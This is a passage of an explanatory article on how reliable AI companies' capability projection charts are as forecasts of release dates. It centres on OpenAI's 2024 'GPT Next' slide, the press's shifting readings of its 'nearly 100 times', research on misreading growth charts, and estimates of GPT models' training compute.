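# How reliable are AI companies' capability projection charts as forecasts of release dates?

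## What the charts show, and what a forecast of a release date must contain

A capability projection chart shows the ability or performance a company expects from products it has not yet released. AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish these charts, as do chip makers, above all Nvidia, the dominant supplier of the processors that train and run AI models. The charts often include a multiplier, a claim that a coming product will be some number of times better or faster than an earlier one, and dates along the bottom. Journalists, investors and customers tend to read those dates as a release schedule.

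Some of the charts show a row of bars or a rising curve, with one step for each model generation, meaning a whole-number change in a model's name, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In 2024 the head of OpenAI's Japanese office showed one with bars for GPT-3 and GPT-4 and a much taller bar for "GPT Next", a model expected that year with a hundredfold increase in performance. Within days OpenAI said the graph was illustrative and did not show the company's real timeline, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024).

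A company can set a dated milestone without any bars, by naming a capability and a month. The Decoder reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a plan for a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Such a milestone concerns what a system inside the company can do, so the company could reach it without selling anything.

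Chip makers publish roadmaps that list products by year. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap placed a processor called Rubin in the second half of 2026, the larger Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 and a successor, Feynman, in 2028, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Draws GPU System Roadmap Out To 2028*. Buyers use these roadmaps to plan. A rack, a cabinet of linked processors, costs several million dollars, and customers need money, land, power and cooling ready when the machines arrive, as The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) explains. That probably gives Nvidia a stronger reason to keep to its dates than a model developer has to keep to the dates on a conference slide.

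### What the vertical axis measures

Many claims about future models are based on training compute. A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. Chip specifications use a similar word, "flops", for operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total.

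An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a training run with 100 times the compute of an earlier one is two orders of magnitude larger. The developer in the illustration could complete the larger run in the same hundred days with ten times as many chips, each ten times as fast. The same increase in compute would take a thousand days, or nearly three years, with ten times as many chips of the old speed.

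Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous general collection of documents, and picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. In post-training, the developer trains it further with selected examples, human ratings and tasks whose answers a computer can check, until it follows instructions, solves problems in steps and declines dangerous requests. A chart of pre-training compute leaves out both the time that post-training takes and the improvement it produces, which accounts for some of what users notice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened the security of its research systems. A pause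 like that delays a release without changing the amount of pre-training compute on the chart.

The height of a bar might stand for training compute, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), a test score, a chip's speed or a cost. A multiplier that holds for one of these need not hold for any other. If a model answers 60 of 100 exam questions correctly and its successor answers 96, correct answers have risen by a factor of 1.6, while errors have fallen tenfold, from 40 to 4. Both figures are accurate, but neither shows how much compute the developer used. No successor could give 100 times as many correct answers as the first model, because the exam has only 100 questions. A claimed hundredfold gain in "performance" therefore has no meaning until the chart's maker says what was multiplied. The "GPT Next" bars showed relative performance, which is not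 a unit, on a slide titled "OpenAI Vision". The Decoder took that title as a hint that the picture was not actual mathematics.

Even on a well-defined axis, the size of an improvement depends on the baseline. Nvidia said its planned Vera Rubin rack would run models at 3.6 exaflops (3.6 × 10^18 operations a second), with numbers stored in a compact 4-bit format. The Next Platform calculated that this was 3.3 times the speed of the rack due in late 2025 and 5 times the speed of the one already on sale. Anyone who quotes "five times" without naming the older machine is using the more flattering comparison, perhaps without noticing. The number format also matters. The late-2025 rack managed 1.1 exaflops in the 4-bit format but only 0.36 in the 8-bit format that Nvidia quotes for training, so dividing the new machine's 4-bit figure by the old machine's 8-bit figure would give a meaningless multiplier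 of 10.

### What makes a dated statement a forecast

A clear vertical axis shows how much better the product should be, but whether the date beside it is a forecast depends mainly on whether anybody could later mark it right or wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, proposed testing a question by asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could give it a definite answer. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, recommends this test in its guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions*. "Will AI get much better in 2027?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "much better" means, while "Will any paying customer be able to use a model that OpenAI has named GPT-7 by 31 December 2027?" passes.

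A forecast of a release date must define the event clearly enough to settle odd cases. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises question writers to decide in advance what counts and to name the document or announcement that would prove it. The forecast also needs a date or a window, such as "2026" (twelve months) or "the second half of 2026" (six months).

Ideally, a forecast should also include a probability, because outsiders can't tell from a date alone how confident the company was. Suppose a company shows a product under 2027 and the product arrives in February 2028. The miss is unremarkable if the company thought it had an even chance of making 2027, since half of such dates should slip, but it is a real error if the company was 95 percent sure.

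If a forecast includes a probability, anyone can score it once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score, which was first used for weather forecasts. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, explains the method. Each possible answer is coded as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. Lower is better. Someone who put 70 percent on a release by the end of the year, and so 30 percent on no release, scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 if the product ships in time and 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 if it does not. Someone who put 50 percent on each answer scores 0.5 either way. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a careless guess can turn out right. An average over many forecasts is more informative, but most companies have published too few dated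 charts to compute one, and those charts don't include probabilities.

Company charts lack probabilities, a problem they share with many older forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that it was hard to learn much from past forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead, because they were often too vague to judge and their makers rarely put numbers on their confidence. Company charts ought to be easier to check, since they usually look one to three years ahead and a product launch is a public event.

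The dates a company publishes may be goals rather than predictions. When OpenAI set its goals for 2026 and 2028, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). A reporter at The Information called the same dates a "very specific prediction". A company may sensibly set a goal that it expects to miss, so scoring the goal as a forecast judges the company on a claim it did not make. Goals still carry some information about timing, because companies put people and money behind them.

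### Announcement, restricted access and release

A company can announce a product, then give it to a chosen group, then open it to everybody, with weeks or months between the steps. The most useful release date is the last of these, when the general public, or any customer willing to pay, can use the product. Hardware has a similar split between announcing and shipping. The Next Platform called the dates on Nvidia's 2025 roadmap "a bit slippery" because Nvidia had announced some of the chips in the 2025 column a year earlier.

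A company can announce a model and let customers use it without releasing it. On 26 March 2026 a data leak revealed an unreleased Anthropic model called Claude Mythos, and the company confirmed that some customers were already testing it. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that general access would be dangerous. It therefore limited access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, although it hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to all its users. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote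 that Anthropic "didn't release" its latest model. Dozens of organisations were using it, and they would pay by the token, the unit of text in which developers bill, once their free credits ran out. This still was not a release, because a model is released only when anyone willing to pay can use it.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. A weaker model answers requests to Fable 5 about sensitive subjects such as hacking or biology. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to approved partners. General access to a model of this class came nine weeks after restricted access, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) treated the change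 as a striking reversal. Either 7 April or 9 June is a reasonable answer to when Mythos came out.

Kalshi and Polymarket run prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Polymarket's rules covered any model that Anthropic officially called "Mythos-class" and that the general public could use. Its market on a release by 9 June resolved Yes, according to the archived copy in Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026). Kalshi also required public access, but its rules specified "a model called Mythos", and Fable 5 had a different name. Kalshi's contracts for 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September all settled No, according to Hari's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026). A trader who had known the exact day the public would get the technology would have won on one site and lost on the other, because the rules defined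 different events. Both definitions were precise, but a precise definition helps only if it matches the event the reader cares about.

Fable 5 was also withdrawn for a time, which neither market's question covered. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then the government had let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). OpenAI also received a request to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

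How much this ambiguity matters depends on how finely a chart divides time. The Mythos dates all fall in 2026, so a yearly chart that showed 2026 would have been right whichever date counted as the release. On a quarterly chart, 7 April and 9 June both fall in the second quarter, but the return on 1 July falls in the third. If the nine weeks between restricted access and general release had begun in November, the two would have fallen in different years.

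Most capability projection charts name no event as exact as the ones these markets used, and they give no probability. Many do name a year, but how useful is that year for predicting when a product will ship?

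## The "GPT Next" slide of 2024 and how it was read

Between May and September 2024, two OpenAI employees showed audiences a slide with a model called "GPT Next" following GPT-4. Much of the press interpreted the year given for that model as its release date.

Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, first showed the slide on 22 May at VivaTech, an annual technology fair in Paris, while demonstrating ChatGPT's voice features. It was a graph of how the company's models might grow over the next few years, with a GPT-3 era, a GPT-4 era, a point marked "today" and then GPT-Next. Ryan Morrison, who covered the talk in Tom's Guide's *Is OpenAI scrapping GPT-5?*, concluded that something with that code name would arrive by the end of the year. He suspected it would be a larger and better-trained version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nine days earlier. From the graph he expected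 a noticeable but modest improvement at first, with the big gains a few years off. The Decoder, covering the same talk, judged the size of the step differently and put the 2024 model "well above GPT-4".

Most early interest was in the name. Morrison took the absence of "GPT-5" as a hint that OpenAI might stop numbering its models. In Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 successor might not be GPT-5*, Kevin Okemwa guessed that "GPT-Next" was only a placeholder until the company chose a better name. OpenAI confirmed that guess more than three months later.

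Other evidence about timing was mixed. In the same week as Huet's talk, Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, showed a similar graphic at Microsoft's Build developer conference. The Decoder took it to suggest a much more powerful OpenAI model by the end of 2024. Sam Altman had said earlier in May that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4. But OpenAI also wrote in a blog post that month that it had only "recently begun" to train its next frontier model, and in November 2023 Altman had told journalists that timelines for such things were very hard to predict. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's lead Japan exec teases 'GPT Next'* mentioned both statements when the slide reappeared in September, but few other reports mentioned either.

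### What Nagasaki showed and said

In early September 2024, Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI Japan, spoke at the KDDI Summit, a business conference held by the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. A blurry photograph of the screen behind him shows a timeline, which OODA Loop transcribed as "GPT-3 Era" in 2021, "GPT-4 Era" in 2023, "GPT Next" in 2024 and "Future Models" in "202x".

The "202x" on the slide's last entry is a reason to take the 2024 seriously, because it makes the plain "2024" beside GPT Next look deliberate. But the slide's years did not strictly mark when customers could first use a model, even for models that already existed. The slide started the "GPT-3 Era" in 2021, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and sold access to it that year through a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021.

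Nagasaki's spoken words were vaguer about timing than his slide. Tachiki Matsuura reported the talk in Japanese for the technology site ITmedia, and on 3 September an X user posted the central quotation. *OpenAI clarifies GPT Next confusion* (Demirkaya, 2024) reproduced the post, in which Nagasaki says that GPT Next will come out *izure*, meaning "sooner or later" or "eventually". The post mentions a year only in the user's own comment that the slide clearly said 2024. OODA Loop could not tell from Matsuura's article whether Nagasaki had promised a 2024 delivery aloud.

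In the same sentence, he said that the model would evolve nearly 100-fold "judging by the past record" (*kako no jisseki kara mite*). An automated translation rendered the phrase as "based on past achievements", and other English reports used "judging by past performance". The phrase shows that Nagasaki was extrapolating from the growth between earlier models, as others in the industry had done before, rather than reporting a measurement of a model OpenAI had built. He did not specify what would grow 100-fold, and the sentence does not contain the words "than GPT-4", although nearly every English headline added them.

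Reports also disagreed about the type of chart. The Decoder described a bar chart with one bar each for GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT Next, while Dataconomy (2024) called it a line graph. A curve drawn over a row of bars would fit both descriptions. The type of chart affects how readers interpret the dates. A row of bars shows three separate products, while a line has a value at every moment, so readers may use it to look up what a model will be able to do in, say, mid-2025.

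Viewers could not check the multiplier from either version. If each generation were exactly 100 times the one before and GPT Next's bar were a metre tall, then on an ordinary scale GPT-4's bar would be one centimetre tall and GPT-3's a tenth of a millimetre, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies by ten, the three bars would rise in equal steps, and GPT Next would look like no bigger an advance than GPT-4 had been. The Decoder described GPT-3 and GPT-4 as relatively close together, both visible, with GPT Next far above them. That matches neither scale, so whoever made the slide probably chose the heights for effect.

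### How "nearly 100 times" changed in the retelling

Within a few days, journalists had interpreted the slide's unspecified quantity in several incompatible ways. The Decoder's first report, on 3 September, took it to be performance. A day later, the summary of DailyAI's *OpenAI Japan CEO talks about "GPT Next"* (2024) stated without qualification that the new model would offer "some 100x more processing power than GPT-4". Lower down, the article's writer, Sam Jeans, acknowledged that it was nearly impossible to tell what Nagasaki was quantifying, and gave extra processing power as only one possible meaning.

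Other coverage called the model "more powerful", the phrase that spread furthest. The Hans India's *GPT-Next 100 Times More Powerful Than GPT-4* used it in the headline but wrote "100 times more capable" in the text, as though the two meant the same. A reader could take "powerful" to mean either the computing power that goes into a model or the model's ability.

Another retelling explained where the gain would come from. *Representative of OpenAI Japan, Nagasaki*, a post on the forum of the investment app Moomoo, begins with the same sentences as the Japanese post on X and is apparently a translation of the whole post. After the quotation, the writer guessed that the 100-fold figure "probably" meant effective compute, which includes improvements in architecture (the internal design of the model) and learning efficiency as well as additional hardware. The post also forecast two models. The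 first would come out in 2024, with about as much raw computing as GPT-4 and the help of a small version of Strawberry, OpenAI's code name for a project on step-by-step reasoning. The second, code-named Orion, would follow in 2025 with ten times the computing, for a total gain of three orders of magnitude over GPT-4.

Other sites repeated the explanation without the original hedge. TelecomLive's *OpenAI Japan CEO opens up about GPT-Next* attributed the gain to better architecture "based on reports". Coinlive, relaying a cryptocurrency news service called BlockBeats, omitted even that qualification and said the gain came from optimised architecture and learning efficiency rather than computing resources alone. It also dated the summit to 5 September, although the quotation had been on X since the 3rd, and said OpenAI planned the release for later in the year. The explanation had begun as a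 stranger's guess, but The Hans India wrote that the announcement by Nagasaki, an OpenAI executive, had "confirmed" it. Nothing in the quotation that circulated from ITmedia supports that.

Particle.news' *OpenAI Clarifies GPT-Next Confusion Amid Speculation on Future AI Models*, a digest of other outlets' stories, comes last in this line and describes GPT Next as "100 times more efficient than GPT-4, using similar computational resources". The efficiency claim follows from the guess on X. If effective compute rises 100-fold while raw compute stays the same, better algorithms must account for the whole increase. DailyAI's "processing power" implies the opposite, with 100 times the hardware and no gain from algorithms. The two readings have different consequences for the release date, because a hundredfold increase in hardware has to wait for data centres and chips, whereas better algorithms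 could arrive without any new building.

Some accounts of the slide also included remarks by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In a talk at Dartmouth College, she had compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a high-school student, and had said she expected the next generation to reach the level of a PhD on specific tasks. The Hans India applied the PhD comparison to GPT-Next, and Demirkaya applied it to GPT-5. Nagasaki had not described the product that way, and Murati had not been at the event.

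### OpenAI's correction

By 6 September an OpenAI spokesperson had told Mashable, an American news site, that "GPT Next" was a placeholder and that the graph was illustrative and did not show a timeline of releases. The Decoder, which updated its article the next day, added that according to the company the graph suggested how much stronger the models might become over time. OpenAI had therefore withdrawn the dates on the horizontal axis but kept the upward trend. None of these accounts reports that the company explained or retracted the figure of 100.

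Reports of the correction then differed. The Decoder understood "GPT Next" to be a placeholder name for OpenAI's upcoming model, which implies that there was such a model. Dataconomy reported that it was a placeholder for how future models could evolve, not a product. Demirkaya concluded that GPT Next was "an update", which no OpenAI spokesperson seems to have said. The difference between the first two accounts matters for estimating a release date, because the slide could show a plan to ship a model in 2024 only if the name referred to an actual model.

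The Decoder called the company's explanation "a bit naive". OpenAI Japan, OpenAI and Microsoft had all recently shown comparable timelines, Altman was promising a significant leap with GPT-5, and such statements set expectations. The site argued that it would be odd to share these projections without planning to launch a better model that year.

That objection is persuasive about the company's responsibility, since a firm whose staff keep showing a dated graph should expect people to read the date. It is weaker as evidence about timing. Two of the three talks used the unusual label "GPT Next", so the speakers probably worked from the same slides, and three talks repeating one company's view are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Scott worked for a partner that had good reason to repeat OpenAI's account. Agreement on 2024 would have been much stronger evidence if three groups had estimated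 the date separately. The Decoder's inference that a better model was planned may well have been right, but a plan to launch in a given year doesn't guarantee a launch that year.

### What OpenAI released

On 12 September 2024, nine days after the quotation from Nagasaki's talk began to circulate, OpenAI released a new kind of model, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users and selected developers. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, the fuller model of which o1-preview was an early version, ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and was more accurate than people with PhDs on a test of physics, biology and chemistry. OpenAI tightly limited use at first, and its companion announcement (2024) gave the allowance as 50 queries a week as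 of 17 September.

The model came out in 2024, grew out of the Strawberry project, and was a large improvement on difficult reasoning tasks. This roughly matched the forecast in the anonymous post on X, which put Orion's release in 2025. But the model did not have a GPT number, and OpenAI did not present it as the next bar on the chart.

Reporters expected a model called Orion to replace GPT-4. In October 2024 the news site The Verge reported that OpenAI would launch it to partners by December, and warned that the date could change. Android Authority reported that Altman called the story "fake news out of control". On 26 October a spokesperson told The Verge that OpenAI would not release Orion that year, though it planned to release "a lot of other great technology", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024). This firm statement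 about timing, made seven weeks after OpenAI disowned the slide's timeline, turned out to be correct.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and presented it as a research preview. Subscribers paying $200 a month and developers with paid accounts got it at once, while subscribers on cheaper plans had to wait about a week, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025). OpenAI had trained it with more computing power and data than any of its earlier models, so it fitted the idea of a bigger next bar. But OpenAI wrote in its white paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, meaning one that advances what AI systems can do.

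OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two weeks later, the computer scientist Cal Newport called it "long-awaited" in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

Whether the slide was right about 2024 therefore depends on which product was GPT Next. If it was o1-preview, the slide was correct with more than three months to spare. If it was GPT-4.5, OpenAI missed the end of 2024 by 58 days, and if it was GPT-5, by just over seven months. Nobody can settle which it was, because the company had said that the name stood for no particular product. For the same reason, the forecast would have failed the clairvoyant test on the day Nagasaki gave his talk. A later OpenAI web page, which compares answers from successive models, counts against 2024. It dates the generations 2018, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, which includes the 2021 and 2023 of Nagasaki's slide but not 2024.

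### How people read growth charts

Nagasaki told his audience that AI grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor in each period. Experiments going back half a century have found that people are very bad at extending such growth by eye. For *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave volunteers rising series of numbers or graphs and asked them to extrapolate without calculating. In one series, an index of pollution went from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, multiplying by about 2.7 each year. Five more years at that rate would bring it to about 22,000. In many cases two-thirds of the volunteers gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, which for this series would mean below 2,200. The errors were worse when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

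More data does not seem to help either, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). Instruction did help in a later study. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that in March 2020 Americans tended to think of the coronavirus as spreading in a straight line, and that their estimates rose when they were told to avoid that error. This conflicts with Wagenaar and Sagaria's result, perhaps because people in 2020 were estimating something that mattered to them over a few days, while Wagenaar and Sagaria's volunteers were extending an abstract series over years.

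A reader who underestimates a curve will expect a given level of ability later than the chart projects. Suppose a chart begins at 1 and reaches 10 after one year. If growth is exponential, the chart reaches 100 after two years. Someone who extends the first year's rise in a straight line adds 9 a year and would expect 100 after eleven years.

In the GPT Next episode, the press made the opposite mistake and expected the product too early. No one had to extrapolate, because the slide showed a year and the speaker gave a multiplier. Misjudged exponential growth therefore explains little of what went wrong in September 2024. It is more likely to matter when a chart shows only a curve and readers must work out the date themselves.

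A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, and people extend straight lines well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested this with 521 participants in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022). They asked people to continue linear or exponential trends in scatterplots, either by pointing at the next position or by giving a number. Participants continued linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential trends when the points were scattered. Using a logarithmic scale or showing a smooth curve reduced the error. Participants who knew more mathematics also did better.

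Logarithmic scales make it harder to compare amounts. Romano, Sotis, Dominioni and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the same figures for coronavirus deaths, half on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. When asked in which of two weeks more people had died, some 84 percent of the linear group answered correctly, against 41 percent of the logarithmic group. The mistake is easy to make because, on a logarithmic axis, a rise from 10,000 to 50,000 deaths takes up only seven-tenths as much space as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, although it adds more than four times as many deaths.

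Scientists also misread logarithmic graphs. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (2018), Menge, MacPherson, Bytnerowicz and colleagues surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, who regularly see such graphs in their journals. The 623 members who completed the questionnaire each saw graphs with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. Overall, 93 percent interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56 percent for the logarithmic graphs. On some questions the gap was far wider, with 86 percent against 9 percent.

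On a capability projection chart, a logarithmic axis is therefore better for judging when a trend will reach some level, and a linear axis is better for judging how much bigger one model is than another. The GPT Next slide apparently had no labelled vertical scale, so readers could judge neither from it, and the only figure they could repeat was the spoken "nearly 100 times".

### Whether corrections and disclaimers work

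The press reported OpenAI's correction within days, but some outlets kept repeating the number. Particle.news included it in a summary of the correction. In late October, while covering the dispute over Orion, Android Authority still told readers that an OpenAI executive had teased a model up to 100 times more powerful than GPT-4.

Psychologists call this persistence the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a storage closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas for the fire and its smoke, even though they could recall the correction. They relied on the false detail much less when the messages gave another cause for the fire.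 When a correction removes part of an explanation without replacing it, people appear to fill the gap with what they heard first.

The effect of misinformation that remains after a correction is modest on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a correlation of about 0.05 remained after correction, or a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's answers. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error, and worse after a delay, when people had heard the error many times, or when a credible source had supplied it.

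By those measures, OpenAI's statement had one advantage, because it came from the company whose executive had shown the slide. But the slide had come from the company too, and dozens of sites had repeated the number for several days. Participants in the laboratory studies all read the correction, but many people who saw the headline "100 times more powerful" in early September probably never saw an article about the placeholder, which was perhaps the larger problem. The statement also left the kind of gap that Johnson and Seifert described, because it gave a new explanation for the name and the graph but not for the figure of 100.

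A warning on the slide itself would have reached everyone who saw it, though its effect would have depended heavily on the wording. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) found that a detailed advance warning about how retracted information continues to affect people's reasoning reduced that effect more than a general reminder that the media don't always check facts. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) tested warnings in a setting closer to a company's projections, advertisements for investment funds that boasted of high past returns. The standard American disclaimer, that past performance does not guarantee future results, changed neither people's willingness to invest nor the returns they expected. A blunter disclaimer, that high returns generally do not persist, worked much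 better.

The word "illustrative" is close to the standard disclaimer. An audience can infer from it that the picture is imprecise, but not in which direction it is likely to be wrong. The slide would have been harder to turn into a headline about a launch if it had read "OpenAI has not scheduled this model, and we do not know whether it will be ready in 2024."

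## Where a figure like "100 times" comes from

The most likely source of Nagasaki's "nearly 100 times" is a rule OpenAI used to number its models. OpenAI published a discussion among staff who had pre-trained GPT-4.5 on 11 April 2025, according to Alan D. Thompson's timeline of GPT models. One of them explained that the company treated "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment", meaning 100 times the training compute. A half-number is therefore a tenfold increase, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, and the GPT-4.5 team had aimed for "another 10x jump".

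The link between this rule and the "GPT Next" slide is an inference. Nagasaki said only that he was judging by the past record, and he spoke seven months before the discussion appeared. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing power AI developers use, puts the historical increase in OpenAI's training compute at around 100 times for each whole version number. If the inference is right, Nagasaki's figure was the usual increase in training compute between generations.

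### How well the GPT models fit the rule

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of its recent models, so outsiders estimate it from leaks and reports, usually in one of two ways. The first multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model uses one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and training takes about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter.

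tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* applies this method to GPT-4. According to reports, GPT-4 uses 280 billion parameters per token, and OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method estimates compute from the chips used. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 days. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, and OpenAI reportedly got about a third of that speed in practice, which again gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement is reassuring, although both sets of reports may come from the same leak. The post's third estimate multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100. This assumes the numbering rule, so it can't be used to test the rule.

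| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 10^21 | |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | about 300 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | about 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2 × 10^26 | about 10 |
| GPT-5 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | below 1 |

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training, which puts GPT-2 at about 10^21 FLOP. Training compute therefore grew about 300 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 70 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a geometric mean of about 140. "100 times" is a fair rounded description of those two steps, but two steps are a short record for projecting a third.

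The estimate for GPT-4.5 is less certain than it looks in the table. In its work on OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the chip that followed the A100, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentile in both cases). Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives 3.6 million to 16.5 million H100-days. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, which makes GPT-4's run worth about 750,000 H100-days. If OpenAI ran both clusters equally efficiently, GPT-4.5 would have used between 5 and 22 times GPT-4's compute. The intended factor of ten is near the middle of that range, but the outside evidence is also consistent with six or twenty.

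GPT-5 was an exception to the rule. A hundredfold increase from GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

OpenAI did not return to the rule with GPT-6. Two 100-fold increases from GPT-4 would have required 2 × 10^29 FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to average about 2 × 10^17 operations a second, some 200 times what an H100 can do, and no chip comes close. The reported run used 9 million to 12 million chip-days, which is within the range for GPT-4.5 before allowing for newer, faster chips. Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 therefore looks right, though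 the increase was far less than 100-fold.

### Effective compute

To compare runs from different years, forecasters use effective compute, which is a simple product:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for the same result since a reference year. If developers in 2025 need 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2023, efficiency has risen by a factor of 8. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 then counts as 8 × 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods.

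Researchers estimate this factor by collecting many models' scores on the same test and tracking how the compute needed for a given score falls over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

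That interval has a large effect on a multiplier. Over the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, algorithms become 8 times more efficient if the compute they need halves every 8 months, about 3 times if it halves every 14 months, and 28 times if it halves every 5 months. With ten times the raw compute, GPT-4.5 would have 80 times GPT-4's effective compute on the central estimate, with a range of 33 to 280 times across the interval. tmychow assumes a gain of 4 times a year, which gives 160. Depending on the rate chosen, GPT-4.5 was either well short of a hundredfold step or well past one. These figures leave out the uncertainty in the raw compute and the risk that a rate measured up to 2023 no longer held.

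The formula also helps test a guess, posted on X in September 2024, that Nagasaki's 100 referred to effective compute. Raw compute rose about 70-fold in the nearly three years between OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and the release of GPT-4. Effective compute would have risen more than 350-fold even at the slowest rate in the interval, and more than a thousandfold at the central rate. A projection based on past growth in effective compute should have been far more than 100, so his figure fits raw compute better.

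### Why 100 times the compute is not 100 times the ability

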